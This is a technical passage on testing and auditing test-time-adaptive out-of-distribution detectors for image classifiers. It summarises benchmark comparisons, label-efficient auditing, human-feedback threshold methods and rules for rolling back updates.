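In the trial, the developer builds streams from known ID inputs and known outliers and hides the labels from the detector. Each of these steps prevents a particular false conclusion:

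1. Run a frozen baseline on the same streams with the same allowed false-alarm rate. Otherwise the update gets credit for outliers that the original detector would have caught. Balachandran's protected memory looked harmless until a frozen detector with the full allowance caught more.
2. Score each input before the detector learns from it. A detector that matches an outlier to its own stored copy may otherwise appear to recognise new outliers.
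3. Vary π, for example over 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. A gain at 0.5 could otherwise pass for a gain at any rate. AUROC is undefined at π = 0, so measure false alarms and classification accuracy there, then test the updated detector on a separate set with outliers to see whether it can still detect them.
4. Present the same inputs in random order and in bursts. Random order can hide the failures that occur when a memory fills with ID inputs between bursts ("How wrong updates accumulate, and how to limit them").
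5. Vary the batch size. A method may otherwise seem suited to single inputs when it depends on hundreds of others arriving with them.
6. Choose all settings without the test outliers. Otherwise the result applies only to a developer who already knows what the outliers will be.
7. Report ID classification accuracy, the observed false-alarm rate and AUROC together. AUROC alone can hide a threshold that no longer fits the scores, a higher detection rate may come from flagging more of everything, and both can improve while diagnoses get worse.

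AUROC needs extra care when the detector changes during the test. Suppose an update adds 10 to every score:

| Version | Leaf scores | Flower scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| After the update | 11, 12 | 13, 14 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 3, 4, 13, 14 | 0.75 |

Both versions rank perfectly, but the pooled AUROC compares early flowers with late leaves, which never competed under the same detector.

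Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose nine leaves and one flower arrive in the first week, and one leaf and nine flowers arrive in the second. A detector that gives every input a score of 1 in the first week and 2 in the second has an AUROC of 0.5 in each week but 0.90 for the pooled scores. To avoid both errors, the developer can save copies of the detector at intervals and have each copy score the same labelled test set.

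### A comparison of accuracy and detection

Research on open-set test-time adaptation has mostly measured how well the classifier handles drifted ID inputs. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, June 2026) also examines outlier detection. It compares Tent, OSTTA, UniEnt and a variant called UniEnt+ with SAR, which skips inputs with high entropy or unstable gradients, and SoTTA, which learns only from confident predictions.

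Tent and SAR were also tested with a sigmoid in place of the softmax. A sigmoid gives each class an independent probability, so all classes can have a low probability at once.

In the CIFAR-10-C tests, half of the 200 images in each batch were outliers. These were either house numbers or CIFAR-100 images, and they had the same corruptions as the in-distribution images. All figures are percentages.

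| Method | Accuracy, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 81.7 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| Frozen network, sigmoid | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 87.2 | 77.0 |
| Tent, sigmoid | 85.1 | 83.0 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 77.6 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 86.8 | 80.3 |
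| SAR, sigmoid | 84.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 81.8 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 81.4 |

Every update improved accuracy. With house numbers as outliers, SoTTA had the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the worst detector. UniEnt's advantage over the frozen network shrank from nine percentage points to four when the outliers came from CIFAR-100. On those outliers, changing Tent's output to a sigmoid worked about as well as UniEnt.

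These accuracies also don't account for false alarms, because a correctly classified ID image counts as correct even if the detector would flag it. At the entropy threshold that gave it the best average over both tasks on house numbers, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of outliers but accepted and correctly classified only 65.2% of ID images.

The methods' own filters were often poor. SAR's filter rejected only 9% of the house numbers, so most of them could influence the updates. OSTTA's filter rejected 53% and UniEnt's rejected 77%.

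On ImageNet-C, with corrupted ImageNet-O photographs as outliers, Li and Shelhamer varied the outlier share and did not reset the network between corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) at 25 / 50 / 75% outliers | AUROC (%) at 25 / 50 / 75% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.2 / 18.2 / 18.2 | 43.5 / 43.5 / 43.5 |
| Frozen network, sigmoid | 15.1 / 15.1 / 15.1 | 46.0 / 46.0 / 46.0 |
| Tent | 7.2 / 5.6 / 4.0 | 45.2 / 42.7 / 39.2 |
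| Tent, sigmoid | 8.3 / 7.0 / 5.8 | 45.0 / 45.2 / 45.1 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 38.3 / 35.0 | 43.8 / 43.0 / 41.9 |
| SoTTA | 4.8 / 3.9 / 2.7 | 47.0 / 47.1 / 42.2 |
| SAR | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.4 | 41.4 / 41.0 / 43.8 |
| SAR, sigmoid | 26.2 / 25.7 / 24.9 | 47.2 / 47.8 / 48.2 |
| SAR, group normalisation | 35.3 / 30.2 / 28.7 | 51.3 / 51.7 / 52.9 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 35.5 / 32.4 | 47.2 / 50.1 / 53.6 |
| UniEnt+ | 37.5 / 36.6 / 34.5 | 46.0 / 47.1 / 48.1 |

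Accuracy fell for every adapted network as the share of outliers rose. According to the paper's text, all detection measures also got worse, but the AUROCs rose or stayed level for six of the nine. No AUROC exceeded 54%, so no method was a useful detector in this test.

Even with no outliers in the stream, Tent's accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 18.2% for the frozen network. Adapting for a long time without a reset therefore caused more than half of Tent's drop in accuracy at a 50% outlier share, and the outliers made the drop larger.

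SAR did much better with a vision transformer, reaching AUROCs of 69–71%. But the paper gives no result for the same transformer without updates, so the improvement may come from the network itself.

Li and Shelhamer also placed one, two or three batches of outliers between ID batches. They conclude that the methods are much less sensitive to these bursts than to outliers mixed into every batch. Their results support this only partly, because the share of outliers ranged from 50% to 75% in the streams with bursts, but from 25% to 75% in the mixed streams. When outliers made up 75% of the stream, UniEnt's accuracy was 32.5% with bursts and 32.4% with mixing, and OSTTA's was 35.1% with bursts and 35.0% with mixing.

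The ranking of methods also depended on the data. With artistic renditions of ImageNet classes as ID inputs, SoTTA had an AUROC of 78.0% and UniEnt 39.2%, nearly the reverse of the result on house numbers. No test had an outlier share between 0 and 25%, the range where many deployed detectors would operate.

In the comparison, tuning on types of corruption absent from the tests gave the same thresholds as tuning on the test corruptions. The paper does not describe holding out types of outlier, so a developer who expects unfamiliar outliers still needs step 6.

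### Counting the time an update takes

Most tests supply the next input only after the detector has finished updating. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* supplies inputs as fast as the classifier can process them without adapting. A method that takes three times as long per batch can therefore adapt to only one batch in three, and its most recent version classifies the other two.

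On ImageNet-C without outliers, this raised SAR's error rate from 56.2% to 63.4% and Tent's from 57.3% to 61.6%. The error rate of SHOT, an older and faster method, fell from 59.9% to 59.1%, below both. The error rate of DDA, which repairs each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, rose from 64.4% to 82.0%, the same as the frozen network's.

The evaluation did not cover outlier detection, where skipping inputs could matter even more. At π = 0.01, 10,000 inputs contain about 100 outliers, and a detector that takes four times as long as the stream allows would learn from only about 25 of them.

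### What a few labels buy

Once the detector is in use, a small random audit can check its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 300 ID inputs has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or about 1.3 percentage points. An audit of this size can detect a rise to 10%, but not to 6%. If 1% of inputs are OOD (π = 0.01), an expert has to label only about 303 random inputs to find 300 ID ones.

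Checking the miss rate takes far more labelling, because the expert would have to label about 10,000 random inputs to find 100 outliers. Choosing likely outliers for labelling more often reduces this work, and weights can correct for the uneven sampling. An outlier that had probability q of being chosen counts 1/q times.

Take the earlier detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 33% miss rate, and 10,000 inputs that include 100 outliers. Suppose most of the missed outliers score just below the threshold:

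| Group | Inputs | Outliers | Share labelled | Labels | Outliers found on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 562 | 67 | 100% | 562 | 67 | 1 |
| Accepted, highest 1,000 scores | 1,000 | 28 | 50% | 500 | 14 | 2 |
| Accepted, other scores | 8,438 | 5 | 5% | 422 | 0.25 | 20 |

The weighted counts average 67 + 28 + 5 = 100, so the estimated miss rate is about right on average. The estimate takes 1,484 labels and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 4,000 labels to match that error. This advantage disappears if many missed outliers have low scores, because each one found in the last group counts as 20. Labelling none of that group would be worse, because the audit could then never find the outliers that the detector scores as most normal.

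### Setting the threshold from expert labels

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use such weighted labels to update the threshold continuously. The "false positives" in the title are missed outliers. The aim is to keep the miss rate at or below a limit α, such as 5%, with as few false alarms as possible:

1. Start by flagging every input.
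2. Have an expert label all flagged inputs and a random share p of the accepted ones, 20% in the experiments.
3. Estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold from the outliers found so far, giving weight 1/p to those found among accepted inputs.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate plus a safety margin ψ is at most α, and repeat with the next input.

The margin is

ψ = √((3c/N) · [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)])

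Here N is the number of outliers found, L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor c = 1 − β + β/p² depends on β, the fraction of the N outliers that came from accepted inputs. A smaller p reduces the number of labels needed but widens the margin. For example, with p = 0.2 and β = 0.05, c is 2.2 and the margin is about 1.5 times as wide as with β = 0.

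After an initial period, the margin holds for all candidate thresholds and all times at once. An ordinary confidence interval would be unsafe because the system checks it after every input and earlier thresholds determine which inputs get labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, after that period, the miss rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes independent inputs from a fixed mixture, but only a change in the outliers alters the miss rate at a given threshold.

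The experiments used smaller constants in the margin, chosen by simulating coin tosses, so the proof does not cover them. On synthetic scores with α = 5%, the system needed this many inputs before it could accept any without an expert, and before its miss rate came within one percentage point of the limit:

| π | Inputs before the first automatic acceptance | Outliers among them | Inputs until within one point of the limit |
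|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |
| 0.05 | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 0.1 | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 0.2 | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |

The number of outliers needed is nearly constant, at about 354. If 1% of inputs are outliers (π = 0.01), experts would therefore have to label about 35,000 inputs before the detector could accept anything by itself. With the margin from the theorem, 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.2, the number of outliers needed would rise to about 17,000.

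With a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, the method kept the miss rate below the 5% limit while the outliers stayed the same, whereas a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs gave a miss rate far above it. When the outliers changed, the method's miss rate exceeded the limit until the system had collected enough new ones. Using only the most recent outliers shortened this period, but it also kept the margin wide, which caused more false alarms.

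### Learning the score from labels as well

A better threshold can't fix a score that ranks inputs poorly, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labelled outliers to train a new score, a small network on top of the classifier's features. The system replaces the old score only if the new one accepts clearly more known ID inputs at its own safe threshold. With 10,000 such inputs and 95% confidence, the required difference is about 4 percentage points.

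Starting from the energy score on CIFAR-10, ASAT eventually accepted over 40% more ID inputs than threshold updates alone, with the miss rate still below 5%. The guarantee again covers a different version from the one tested. It assumes that each new threshold is set using labels collected after the score is trained, whereas the experiments reused the training labels, which can make a new score look safer than it is. When the outliers changed, ASAT at first missed more of them than threshold updates alone because its score had specialised in the old ones.

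Both systems need many labels. In ASAT's synthetic tests with π = 0.2, experts labelled 36,000 of 100,000 inputs even when the audit covered 5% of the accepted ones. When the limit on misses was tightened from 5% to 1%, experts had to label all of the first 66,000 inputs.

*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for at most 5% of a stream of medical images. It requests labels for images that score just on the accepted side of an estimated boundary, and stores those images' features. It then raises the scores of later images that resemble confirmed outliers more than confirmed ID images, with an extra adjustment for close matches. It scores each image before using that image's label.

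Over four datasets, this lowered OODD's average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. Labelling randomly chosen images instead gave 71.0% without the extra adjustment and 62.5% with it, so most of the gain came from how the system used the labels. Choosing images by score added only about two points. The labels came from the benchmarks rather than from physicians at work. They also can't serve as an audit, because images outside the chosen range of scores could not be labelled.

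Even correct labels can make a detector worse if it stores every labelled example. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) adds parts of wrongly flagged normal images to a store of normal examples. Adding every part worsened detection in categories that the store already covered well, so the recommended version adds only parts that differ from the existing examples. In the paper's tests, the expert sees only images that the detector got wrong, but a deployed system would first have to find those images.

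### When to roll back

The developer should fix the criteria for undoing an update before starting, and keep both the frozen detector and the last version that passed. Any of these results would justify a rollback:

- **Clean reserve.** The updated detector flags more known ID inputs than the limit allows, or classifies them less accurately than the application can tolerate. With a 5% limit and 1,000 inputs, two standard errors above the limit is 6.4%.
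- **Current inputs.** It flags at least 23 of 300 randomly chosen ID inputs, which is about two standard errors above 5%. If the frozen detector fails the same audit, the ID inputs have probably drifted and a rollback will not solve the problem.
- **Missed outliers.** The estimated miss rate minus its margin exceeds the limit. Vishwakarma and colleagues treat this as evidence that the outliers have changed, and restart by flagging everything.
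- **No advantage over the frozen detector.** Labels on the inputs where the two verdicts differ do not show a worthwhile gain.

The last check needs few labels because inputs on which both detectors agree cannot affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs. The updated detector alone flags 40 outliers and 80 leaves, and the frozen one alone flags 10 outliers and 70 leaves. By labelling those 200 inputs, the developer learns that the update caught 30 more outliers but raised 10 more false alarms.

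Repeated checks will sometimes fail by chance. A fresh audit with a limit of two standard errors has roughly a 2% chance of triggering a needless rollback, so the chance of at least one over 30 audits is about 50%. A margin that holds at all times, like ψ, avoids this but takes longer to detect real harm.

When outliers are rare, there may be too few labels to tell whether an update helped or hurt. The frozen detector is then the safer default, so the developer should accept the update only with evidence that it helps, as in ASAT's rule for accepting a new score. After a rollback, the developer should also delete the pseudo-labelled examples collected since the last successful check, or the detector may learn the same errors again.
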